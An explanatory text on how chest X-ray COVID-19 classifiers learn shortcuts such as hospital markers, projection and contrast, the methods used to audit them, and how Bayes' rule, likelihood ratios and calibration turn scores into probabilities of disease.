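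The hospitals also have to collect both groups during the same period and process all the images in the same way. Ben Ahmed and colleagues partly did this by training a network on COVID-19 images and older pneumonia images from the Valencia region of Spain, all prepared by one team with the same methods. The AUC on images from other sources rose from 0.38 to 0.63, compared with 0.96 on images from the training sources. The improvement suggests that the network learned more about the disease. But the pneumonia collection, PadChest, ended in 2017, so the year an image was taken still matched its label perfectly, and a large remaining gap was to be expected.

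Researchers can control for age and sex by matching the groups, if the data include them. Roberts and colleagues recommend keeping images in the original hospital format, which records the scanner and its settings, because many public sets discard this information when they convert images to ordinary picture files. They also prefer a public database that checks each submission to one that publishes everything at once. Software can do some of the checking. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools for this, developed with images from 39 centres in seven countries.

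Even when all the images come from the same hospitals, the projection will still correlate with the label if COVID-19 patients are sicker on average, because sicker patients have bedside X-rays. Researchers have to record the projection and make sure that both groups include enough images of each projection.

### Why removing the source afterwards can fail

Researchers working with existing data can try to make a network ignore the source, for example by altering the training images at random, as Harmon and colleagues did. Dack and Dai applied 13 such alterations and also blended pairs of images, but their network still identified which collection 96% of the cropped images came from.

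Another method, adversarial training, adds a second part to the network that is trained to predict the source, or the patient's sex, from the network's features. Training then adjusts the features so that this part fails while the disease prediction stays accurate. A simpler method, reweighting, makes rare combinations count for more during training. Mottez and colleagues compared both with their own method, which replaces only the last layer of the network, and found that it reduced differences between groups of patients at least as well with much less computing.

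These methods need overlap between the groups. In the Stanford data that Mottez and colleagues used, fluid around the lung was equally common in men and women, at 39.8%, so a network can discard information about sex without losing anything it needs to find the fluid. The invented marker data also have some overlap: with 1,000 images of each label, 50 COVID-19 images lack the marker and 50 other images have it. If each of these 100 images counts 19 times, the marker becomes equally common in both groups and its term vanishes. This correction works, but it depends heavily on those 100 images, and any oddity among them also counts 19 times.

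If all COVID-19 images come from one hospital and all the others from a second, there are no COVID-19 images from the second hospital, or other images from the first, to reweight. Adversarial training that removes all information about the hospital would also remove all information about COVID-19, because the disease predicts the hospital in these data. Any difference between the two groups of images could come from the disease or the hospital, and no calculation on these images alone can determine which.

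Adding training images helps only if they break the link between diagnosis and source. Ben Ahmed and colleagues took the network they had trained on German and NIH images and trained it further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from Stanford. Its accuracy on those two sources improved. But each label again came from a single new source, so the network may have learned only two more image styles, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that it learned anything medically relevant. COVID-19 images from Stanford and images of other pneumonias from the same Spanish hospitals in the same months would have been more informative.

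## How to find out what a model relies on

A network that recognises where an image came from can perform well on new images from the same places, so researchers need other ways to find out what it uses. The main ones, from weakest to strongest evidence, are testing it on images from other places, mapping the regions that influenced its output, generating a version of the image that should receive the opposite label, and directly editing one feature.

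DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied all four to COVID-19 detectors of the kind published that year. According to the Allen School (2021), their computer-science school at the University of Washington, at least one such program, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research. Groups had usually published instructions for building a model instead of the model itself, and the same instructions can produce many slightly different networks. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained a standard design, DenseNet-121, as the papers described and, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, audited hundreds of versions.

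DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets. Dataset I was assembled in the way that was usual in 2020. It combined 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, with 408 X-rays from a public repository of images copied from journal articles and websites. The repository also contains other diseases, and 312 of the 408 had the COVID-19 label. Dataset II drew both labels from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 older X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from several. They expected images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts for a network to use.

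### Testing on images from elsewhere

In an external test, researchers run the trained network on images from places that supplied no training data and measure its performance again. Here, each dataset could serve as the external test for networks trained on the other.

| Trained on | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I (US hospital and repository) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
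| Dataset II (Valencia region) | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues say the networks lost half of their performance but don't define "half". The AUC fell by 23% for the networks trained on Dataset I and by 30% for those trained on Dataset II. The description fits if performance means the part of the AUC above 0.5, the value for guessing. By that measure, the networks trained on Dataset I fell from 0.492 to 0.26, a loss of 47%, and those trained on Dataset II fell from 0.495 to 0.20, a loss of 60%. Collecting images with both labels from one region had not helped, probably because the year of an image still predicted its label, as in Ben Ahmed and colleagues' Spanish data.

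A drop like this can have other causes. The X-rays from journal articles probably showed the disease clearly, while the Valencia labels came from RT-PCR or antibody tests, so some of those patients may have had clear lungs. A network that had learned what COVID-19 looks like would miss them and seem to fail. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Valencia image as COVID-19 only if a radiologist had also noted definite or possible signs of it, and trained the network again. Its AUC was 0.973 on new Valencia images and 0.74 on Dataset I. The Dataset I result was only 0.04 higher than before, less than its standard deviation across training runs, so the difference in labels explains little of the gap. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts, did no better. Shortcuts remain the best explanation, although the patients in the two datasets may also have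 differed in ways that these checks did not test, such as how ill they were.

An external test can also miss a shortcut that works in both the training data and the external data, such as the link between bedside X-rays and severe illness. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex or the projection of the X-ray, and these networks still had an AUC of at least 0.949 on the other dataset. If COVID-19 patients are more often men in both datasets, a detector can rely on sex and still do well on the external test. This was possible in their data, because in both datasets the collection that supplied the COVID-19 images had a smaller share of women than the comparison collection (36% against 44% in Dataset I, and 43% against 51% in Dataset II).

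Projection was linked to COVID-19 in opposite directions in the two datasets. X-rays with the beam entering from the front were less common in the COVID-19 collection than in the comparison collection in Dataset I (26% against 40%), but much more common in Dataset II (58% against 5%). A network that learned this link from one dataset would do worse on the other.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. They reason that half of it disappeared on images from elsewhere, and that shortcuts that work in both places probably account for some of the rest. This is plausible, but nobody measured how much.

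### Mapping the regions that influenced the score

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a number for how much it raised or lowered the network's output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which gradually changes a reference image, in this case a COVID-19-negative X-ray from the training data, into the image under study. At points along the way, it measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel and multiplies that sensitivity by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. It then averages the results over many points and many reference images.

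Suppose the output rises by 5 for each unit of brightness in a pixel of a corner marker, and by 2 for each unit in a lung pixel. If the marker pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in this image and averages 0.1 in the reference images, it contributes 5 × 0.8 = 4. If the lung pixel has a brightness of 0.6 against an average of 0.4, it contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The map would show the marker pixel as ten times as important as the lung pixel. In a real network the sensitivity changes as the image changes, so the method averages it over steps between the reference images and this one.

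Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, so the networks may have learned something about the disease. But the maps also often highlighted the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, the edges of the image, the letters that mark left and right, and arrows and notes that appeared only in the repository's images. Radiologists don't routinely use these regions to assess COVID-19. In one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

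DeGrave and colleagues suspected that saliency maps of medical classifiers often fail to mark the disease because the classifiers aren't using it. Some other researchers had blamed the maps. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues took 100 X-rays that a network had classified as negative and replaced the 10% of pixels with the highest importance with the corresponding pixels from the average COVID-19 image. This shifted the output more than replacing the same number of random pixels did, which is good evidence that the network relied on the highlighted pixels.

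A map shows where a network is sensitive, but not which property of that region matters. If a map highlights the lungs, the network could be responding to haze from an infection or to the way a scanner sharpens its images. Dack and Dai's network could identify an image's source from little more than the heart and lungs. A few well-chosen maps can also mislead. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only across many.

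### Generating an image with the opposite label

Researchers can also ask how an X-ray would have to change to belong to the other group. DeGrave and colleagues used CycleGAN, which trains two generators. One turns COVID-negative X-rays into images that resemble the COVID-positive ones, and the other does the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, and training pushes the generators to produce images that these networks classify as real. Training also penalises the generators when an image converted to the other label and back differs from the original. This encourages them to preserve whatever the two groups have in common.

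The generators made both lungs paler to add COVID-19 and darker to remove it, as a radiologist would expect. The datasets therefore contained signs of the disease that a network could learn. But the generators also added and removed left-right markers and written notes, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

DeGrave and colleagues then ran the detectors on the converted images but kept the original labels. The AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for networks trained on Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 for networks trained on Dataset II. An AUC so far below 0.5 means that the detectors usually scored images according to the class they had been converted to, so the generators must have changed most of what the detectors used.

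The experiment can't show which change mattered, because the generators altered lungs, markers and borders together. CycleGAN also learns the differences between two collections of images, whether or not a particular detector uses them. A generator may make changes too faint to see, and the researchers would then attribute the reversal to the visible ones.

### Editing one feature

A direct edit changes one feature and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and a negative X-ray. They also copied the shoulders of a negative X-ray into its top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the COVID-19 images. Pasting anything into an image might change a network's output, so they compared each edit with 1,000 edits that used random patches of the same size.

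The outputs are log odds, the scale on which the invented example of the hospital marker added up its clues.

| Edit | Output before | Output after | Reported change | Random patches with a larger effect (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-ray given the negative X-ray's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 | 0 |
| Negative X-ray given the COVID-19 X-ray's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 | 4 |
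| Negative X-ray with its shoulders in the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | +6.57 | 4 |
| Another negative X-ray with its shoulders in the top corners | −8.75 | −3.33 | +5.42 | 6 |

(The printed outputs for the first shoulder edit differ by 6.47, slightly less than the reported change.)

The new marker multiplied the negative X-ray's odds of COVID-19 by e^13.85, or about a million, raising them from about one in a million to even, although nothing in the patient's lungs had changed. This is the study's clearest evidence that a detector used something other than disease.

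The other edits changed the odds greatly but would not have changed the diagnosis at a threshold of 0.5. Swapping the marker on the COVID-19 X-ray divided its odds by about 280, but they had started so high that the score fell only from 0.99995 to 0.988. The network evidently also relied on something else in the image, which could have been the lungs or another mark of the source. After the shoulder edits, both negative X-rays still scored below 0.04.

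The researchers also swapped two markers that the saliency maps had not highlighted. The outputs barely changed, from −1.78 to −1.77 and from 6.26 to 6.35. So the maps correctly identified which markers mattered in these cases, and the network's dependence on markers varied from image to image.

Direct edits can only test features that somebody has already thought of. They also work best on features that a person can cut out and move, unlike the contrast of a whole image. These examples come from only a few X-rays.

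### Checking the data for differences in contrast and sharpness

Researchers can look for a shortcut in the data before they train a detector on it. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) did this for contrast and sharpness, which vary with a hospital's equipment. They randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays from the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR into two halves, altered the contrast of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because the X-rays were all normal and the split was random, the halves differed systematically only in contrast. The researchers trained other networks on sharpness in the same way.

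Zhang and colleagues checked each network in two ways before relying on it. First, it should do no better than guessing on COVID-19 data without the shortcut. They used X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan for this check because patients with positive and negative RT-PCR tests had come to the same hospitals in the same months. Second, the network should separate the groups almost perfectly after the researchers artificially added the shortcut to these X-rays, and all the networks did. Zhang and colleagues call a network that passes both checks a certified shortcut detective.

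They then ran the detectives on other COVID-19 collections. An AUC far from 0.5 means contrast or sharpness alone helps predict who has COVID-19.

| Collection | AUC from sharpness | AUC from contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Ford Health (the exam without a shortcut) | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Valencia region, both groups from early 2020 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (many US institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |
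| COVIDx, the public collection used for COVID-Net | 0.84 | 0.81 |

COVIDx had the problem, and the other collections had little or none of it. A detector trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the Wisconsin, Valencia and MIDRC images. One trained on the Henry Ford data had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

The Valencia result is informative because DeGrave and colleagues had trouble with COVID-19 images from the same regional hospital system. They took their negative images from an older collection, whereas Zhang and colleagues used patients from the same hospitals and months as the COVID-19 cases. The older comparison group may therefore have created the shortcut, although Zhang and colleagues tested only for contrast and sharpness.

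The method can find a collection free of these two shortcuts without examining markers, sex or projection. It can also show that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular detector uses it. The first exam assumes that the Henry Ford data are clean, which the low AUCs there support but do not prove.

### Cropping to the lungs

Removing everything outside the lungs from an X-ray tests whether a network relies on markers, shoulders or borders, and may also keep them from misleading it. Any performance lost when the background is removed must have depended on the background or on the shape of the whole image. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, using 2,678 X-rays from eight sources, labelled COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. They report F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of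 flagged images that are correct and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | F1 score, whole image | F1 score, lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise COVID-19 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Recognise other pneumonia | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Recognise the source of the image | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Cropping could also have removed useful information, so the lower score for COVID-19 doesn't by itself show that the whole-image networks relied on features unrelated to disease. Teixeira and colleagues therefore averaged saliency maps over all their test images. The maps for whole images concentrated on the upper corners, where staff often print notes such as "AP Portable". That note marks a bedside X-ray, so it could predict the label. For images of the lungs alone, the maps mostly followed the shape of the lungs.

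Cropping made an image's source harder to recognise, but the networks still identified images from one collection, which came from a pneumonia-detection competition, with an F1 score of 0.91. Most of the normal images came from that collection.

In another experiment, Teixeira and colleagues trained networks on COVID-19 images from some sources and tested them on COVID-19 images from others, using only the cropped lungs. The AUC was 0.90, which suggests that the networks had learned something about the disease. But the comparison cases in both training and testing included images from the competition, so a network could still have recognised the negatives by their style. Cropping is worth doing because it removes the crudest shortcuts, but a cropped dataset needs the same checks as any other.

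### Adding a finding to an X-ray and retraining on the result

Image generators have improved since 2020, and researchers can now request one specific change. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, a tool that adds a named finding to a real X-ray and is meant to keep the rest of the patient's anatomy. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. When requested, six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of images. Nodules and emphysema appeared less reliably, and the researchers dropped them. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, which may have made the results look better.

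Cooke and colleagues used the tool to audit four existing classifiers that score many findings at once. They added one finding to a normal X-ray and checked whether the scores for the others changed. All four classifiers raised their scores for findings that the researchers had not added. Ark+ raised its scores for every finding when they added a lung mass. In ElixrB, the pneumonia score was among those most affected by unrelated changes. A classifier that behaves like this may be detecting that a patient is ill in general and raising all its scores as a result.

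Part of the effect comes from the generator, which added an enlarged heart that was not in the prompt to 35% to 50% of the images with most other findings, and to 92% of those with fluid in the lungs, where doctors would often expect one. A classifier that raised its score for an enlarged heart in an image where the generator had added one was correct.

The researchers then trained a new classifier on real X-rays together with edited ones, so that the training data showed the same chest with and without each finding. The AUC rose by 3% to 19% in internal tests, and by 1% to 11% for five of the six findings in external tests. The new classifier's scores for unrelated findings also rose much less. But it still scored pneumonia too highly on X-rays with an added mass, and it tended to underrate a finding when another was present, because each edited image had only one added finding. Models trained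 on much larger collections still did better on external data.

Edited images can also introduce a new shortcut. If they all contain a disease, a network could learn to associate the generator's style with disease. RoentMod uses an earlier generator, RoentGen, and Zhang and colleagues found that their contrast detective could separate RoentGen's synthetic X-rays from real ones almost perfectly. The gains on real images from other hospitals suggest that this shortcut wasn't a serious problem for Cooke and colleagues.

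Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built RadCF, a generator that can change the projection, the patient's sex or age, or the fluid around the lung. To test it as an audit with a known shortcut, they trained ten classifiers for fluid around the lung on data in which projection predicted the fluid to an increasing degree. They then used RadCF to switch the projection of each test image. The classifier trained with no built-in link between projection and fluid changed its answer for 11% of the images, while the one trained with the strongest link changed its answer for 47%. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers and didn't reveal the shortcut.

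Retraining on switched images reduced the problem. When the link between projection and fluid was strongest, 59% of answers changed before retraining and 11.5% after. Duplicating images with rare combinations of projection and fluid, or randomly altering the training images, worked less well.

The generator may have caused some of the changed answers. After RadCF switched the projection, a separate classifier's result for fluid matched the image's original label only 73% of the time, compared with 81% after a change of sex and 83% after a change of age. Some switched images may therefore also have gained or lost fluid. RadCF also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the image and the attributes it changes, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that real hospital data probably violate this assumption.

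### Probing the layers of a model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers attach to an intermediate layer of a network to see what information is available there. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes to the image network of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had suggested that a network picks up image-wide noise in its early layers and small objects in its later ones.

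Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts. For pneumothorax, the probes' confidence rose sharply in the last few layers and differed between patients with and without a chest drain, which fits a small object. The last probe had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. They cite a much larger gap for an earlier network, 0.94 against 0.77, so drains appear to matter less here. However, they inspected five images that software had labelled as having no drain and found drains in three. Such errors make the comparison less reliable.

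Differences between X-ray machines seemed to appear in earlier layers, but the test images from one machine included only four patients with a pneumothorax, too few to support a conclusion. A more basic limit of probes is that a layer can contain information that does not affect the model's final answer.

### Swapping the X-ray while keeping the question

Vision-language models answer written questions about an image in words. The wording of a question can help to predict the answer, which gives these models another way to score well without using the lungs. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight publicly downloadable systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. Two of the systems received only the question, and one used only the image.

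The researchers kept each question the same and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one version, the new X-ray had the same label for the finding in the question, so a perfect reader would give the same answer. In the other, it had the opposite label, so a perfect reader would change its answer.

| System | Accuracy | Correct answers kept after a same-label swap | Correct answers changed after an opposite-label swap |
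|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only, 1,852 questions) | 72.2% | 82.3% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 55.3% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 40.7% | 100% | 0% |

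Accuracy on questions where the finding is always present is no evidence that a system can read an X-ray, because a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. LLaVA-Med-7B did answer "yes" to every question, whatever the image. MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% on a subset of 452 such questions without receiving any X-rays. It also did better than two systems that received them.

Four systems did use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one that called for the opposite answer. Their use of the image varied by finding. For pneumonia and consolidation, they changed between 67% and 92% of their correct answers after such a swap. For atelectasis, in which part of the lung collapses, three of the four changed fewer than 6%.

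Swapping the whole X-ray may change the projection as well as the finding, and a model that links bedside X-rays with disease would then often change its answer in the right direction. Lotfinia and colleagues compared how often each system changed its answer after an opposite-label swap and after a same-label swap. The difference was 23 to 42 percentage points for the four systems that used the image. Among the 680 questions in which all the X-rays had the same projection, it was 16 to 34 points. Projection may therefore explain some of the apparent skill, although the smaller set may also have had a different mix of findings.

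A narrower edit blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed only 6% to 34% of the four systems' correct answers. Some X-rays had a second marked region that stayed visible, but the range was similar, 7% to 38%, for X-rays with only one. Many correct answers therefore didn't depend on the marked region. Two radiologists got 86% and 82% of a balanced set of 200 cases right, compared with 50% to 73% for the systems.

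Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five open models on seven findings separately, using 6,048 questions with equal numbers of X-rays that did and didn't show each finding. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax, while MedGemma and Lingshu found 38% and 67% of them. The two that missed every case wrote fluent explanations that described the signs of a collapsed lung and then denied that they were present. They also missed all 432 cases, including the 144 largest, in a second collection where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax.

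HuatuoGPT-Vision detected 64% of the cases labelled "infiltration", so the failure did not extend to every finding. A probe could also recover pneumothorax from the internal layers of both failing models, so some of the information was present but didn't reach the answer. An image swap alone would have shown that the answers never changed, but not why.

The two failing models had overall accuracies of 53% and 52%, which were close to guessing and should have been a warning. MedGemma's problem was harder to see from its overall accuracy, which was the highest at 70%. It detected 95% of the atelectasis cases but also wrongly flagged 68% of the X-rays without atelectasis. Kale and Bajwa left out pneumonia because some age groups had too few cases, so their study doesn't show how well these models detect it.

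### Why a model without shortcuts can still confuse two diseases

Suppose a COVID-19 detector responds only to haze near the outer edges of the lungs. Swapping the markers on the X-rays does not change its scores, its saliency maps cover the lungs, and adding haze to a normal X-ray raises its score. It works equally well in a new hospital with similar patients. None of these checks would reveal that it also gives a high COVID-19 score to a patient with influenza whose lungs show the same haze. The checks fail here because the haze is a real sign of disease that COVID-19 and influenza can share.

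The detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Henry Ford data may be close to this case. Its AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.79 in other hospitals, which means it ranks more than 20 of every 100 pairs of patients with and without COVID-19 in the wrong order. The patients without COVID-19 had negative RT-PCR tests and could have had clear lungs, heart failure or another pneumonia, so the AUC doesn't measure how well the detector separates COVID-19 from other pneumonias alone. A shortcut that works in every hospital, such as X-ray projection, could also keep the AUC steady.

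Generated images can't easily show whether a classifier can tell one type of pneumonia from another. To turn a COVID-19 X-ray into an influenza X-ray, a generator must learn how the two differ, and if the training images for each disease came from different hospitals, it will learn the differences between the hospitals too. RoentMod avoids this problem by adding "pneumonia" to an X-ray without specifying the organism. Its images can show whether a classifier responds to pneumonia, but not whether the classifier can identify the virus or bacterium responsible.

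## How a score becomes a probability of disease

A detector that responds to haze, whichever virus caused it, can still help a doctor who knows how common each virus is that week. Bayes' rule combines the detector's result with what the doctor already knows. It starts from the pre-test probability, the chance that the patient has the disease before the result arrives. A doctor estimates this from how common the disease is among similar patients, then adjusts it for symptoms and known contacts.

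How far a result should move that estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the result is in people with the disease as in people without it.

likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, so a probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

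odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability. The earlier example of the lung sign and the hospital marker used the same multiplication rule in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

### COVNet's positive result in two settings

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect COVID-19 and Community-acquired Pneumonia*, COVNet flagged 89.8% of the COVID-19 scans and 4.2% of the others, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 21.

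In this test set, 29% of the scans came from patients with COVID-19, which is odds of 0.41. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 21.2 gives odds of 8.8, or a probability of 90%. The counts give the same probability, since 114 of the 127 scans the network flagged came from patients with COVID-19.

Now suppose a clinic uses the network on 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have COVID-19. It flags 180 of the 200 patients with the disease and about 415 of the 9,800 without it. Only 180 of the roughly 595 flagged patients, or 30%, have COVID-19. The network's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, but 49 patients now don't have the disease for every one who does, so a false-alarm rate of about 4% produces more false alarms than correct detections.

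The ratio of 21 is uncertain because it rests on only 13 false alarms. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 36, so the probability in the 2% clinic could be anywhere from 20% to 42%. The true interval is probably wider, because the researchers counted scans rather than patients, and some patients had more than one scan.

A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. It lowers the probability from 29% to 4% in the test set and from 2% to 0.2% in the clinic.

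### Weaker evidence from radiologists

The first radiologist in the look-alike study by Elmokadem and colleagues had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 56%. The likelihood ratio of a positive reading is 0.86 / 0.44, or about 2. If a patient's probability of COVID-19 was 30% before the reading, a positive reading raises it only to about 46%. A negative reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers the probability from 30% to about 10%, so this radiologist's negative readings were more informative than the positive ones.

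CT did somewhat better in patients with suspected COVID-19, a group that also includes people with clear lungs. *CT in relation to RT-PCR in diagnosing COVID-19 in The Netherlands*, a prospective study of 193 patients, found likelihood ratios of 2.81 for a positive scan and 0.16 for a negative one. *Diagnostic value of chest computed tomography imaging for COVID-19* pooled 20 studies and found ratios of 3.1 and 0.12. The largest review, a Cochrane systematic review titled *Thoracic imaging tests for the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2022), pooled 69 CT studies with 28,285 participants and found a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 78.3%, which give ratios of 4.0 and 0.17.

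The table applies three of these positive ratios to four pre-test probabilities. Walker, Rothberg and colleagues (2026) reported in *Pathogen Detection Among Hospitalized Adult Patients with and without Severe Community-Acquired Pneumonia* that doctors at 12 Cleveland Clinic hospitals detected COVID-19 in 7.8% of patients with non-severe pneumonia between late 2022 and early 2025, which is close to the table's 8% column.

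| Positive result from | Likelihood ratio | 2% before | 8% before | 30% before | 60% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, against look-alikes | 2.0 | 4% | 15% | 46% | 75% |
| CT in suspected patients, pooled | 4.0 | 8% | 26% | 63% | 86% |
| COVNet, on its own test set | 21 | 30% | 65% | 90% | 97% |

Medical papers often report the result of this calculation as predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who don't. The clinical guideline *Chemoprophylaxis, diagnosis, treatments, and discharge management of COVID-19* gives them for CT with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 37%. The positive predictive value is 1.5% when 1% of patients have COVID-19, 14.2% when 10% do and 48.8% when 39% do. The guideline therefore advises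 against using CT as the main screening method in regions with few cases.

When the disease is very common, negative results become less reliable. The *Radiological Society of North America Expert Consensus Document on Reporting Chest CT* estimates a negative predictive value of 42% where 85% of patients have COVID-19, so more than half of the patients with a negative CT would have the disease.

### Specificity is an average over the comparison group

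The radiologist's 56% is a weighted average of 44% for other viral pneumonias and 63% for nonviral diseases, so it depends on how many patients of each kind the study included.

Including people with clear lungs in the comparison group has a much larger effect. Suppose a reader correctly rules out COVID-19 in 99% of people with clear lungs and 56% of people with look-alike diseases, and detects 86% of COVID-19 cases. The table shows two studies of this reader with different comparison groups.

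| Comparison group | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive result | Probability after a positive result, if 30% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% clear lungs, 20% look-alikes | 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 56% = 90% | 9.0 | 79% |
| 20% clear lungs, 80% look-alikes | 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 56% = 65% | 2.4 | 51% |

A reported specificity of 90% therefore means little unless the study also describes the people without the disease. It can also mislead a doctor who has already seen haze on the scan. The 99% specificity applies only to people with clear lungs, so the relevant figure for this patient is 56% in both rows.

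In the Cochrane review, for example, the pooled specificity of CT was 78.3% among people with suspected COVID-19 and 91.1% among people without symptoms, who have fewer other lung diseases that a reader could mistake for COVID-19. The pooled sensitivity among people without symptoms was only 55.7%, because many infections without symptoms leave the lungs looking normal.

### Several diseases at once

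So far the calculation has had two possibilities, COVID-19 or not. Doctors usually have several diseases in mind, and Bayes' rule extends to any number of them:

P(disease | image) = P(disease) × P(image | disease) / sum of the same product over all the diseases

Here P(disease) is the pre-test probability, and P(image | disease) is the share of patients with that disease whose scans look like this one.

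The example is a scan with ground-glass patches near the outer edges of both lungs. All the numbers in this table are invented, because no single study gives pre-test probabilities for the three settings. In each setting, the first percentage is the probability before the scan and the second is the probability after it.

| Cause | Share of such patients with this image | COVID-19 wave | Influenza season | Cancer clinic |
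|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 60% | 60% → **88%** | 5% → 15% | 5% → 13% |
| Influenza | 25% | 5% → 3% | 45% → **58%** | 5% → 6% |
| Injury from cancer treatment | 40% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 2% | 30% → **54%** |
| Anything else | 10% | 34% → 8% | 49% → 25% | 60% → 27% |

The same image leads to a different diagnosis in each of the three settings. It always favours COVID-19 over influenza by a factor of 2.4 (60% / 25%), but in an influenza season influenza is nine times as common as COVID-19, so influenza is still more likely.

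The probability also depends on which diseases are considered. If the doctor at the cancer clinic forgets treatment injury and divides by the sum of the remaining three products, the probability of COVID-19 rises from 13% to 29%. A classifier like COVNet has the same problem whenever the patient's disease isn't one of its labels, because its scores must add up to 1 over a fixed set of labels.

Real numbers are hardest to find for patients with cancer. *Investigating of the role of CT scan for cancer patients* (Bourdoncle, Eche and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 studies of CT accuracy from early 2020, in which only 34 of the 11,352 patients had cancer. That is too few to show how often COVID-19 and the effects of cancer treatment are confused on CT.

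Real signs can also be much weaker than the ones in the table. Jain, Self and colleagues (2015), in *Community-Acquired Pneumonia Requiring Hospitalization among U.S. Adults*, found consolidation in 73% of the 247 patients with only bacteria detected and 59% of the 530 with only viruses detected, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.24 for bacteria. Of these patients, 32% had bacteria, and consolidation raises the probability of bacteria to just 37%. Consolidation looked far more informative in the Czech study of children, but the doctors there knew the X-ray findings. Jain and colleagues' radiologists didn't know the clinical data, and laboratory tests identified the organisms. Their patients were also adults, so age may explain part of the difference.

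### When a score of 0.8 means 80%

A classifier's score can be read as a probability of disease only if the classifier is calibrated. This means that about 80% of the scans it scores near 0.8 come from patients with the disease, and the same holds for every other score. To check calibration, researchers group scans by score and count the positive cases in each group. Each group needs many scans, because small groups give imprecise estimates. If 16 of 20 scans in a group are positive, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

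The AUC doesn't test calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, but a scan that should get 0.8 would get 0.4. A program can also be calibrated without distinguishing between patients. If it gave every scan in COVNet's test set a score of 0.29, its scores would match the overall rate of disease in that set but would be the same for patients with and without the disease.

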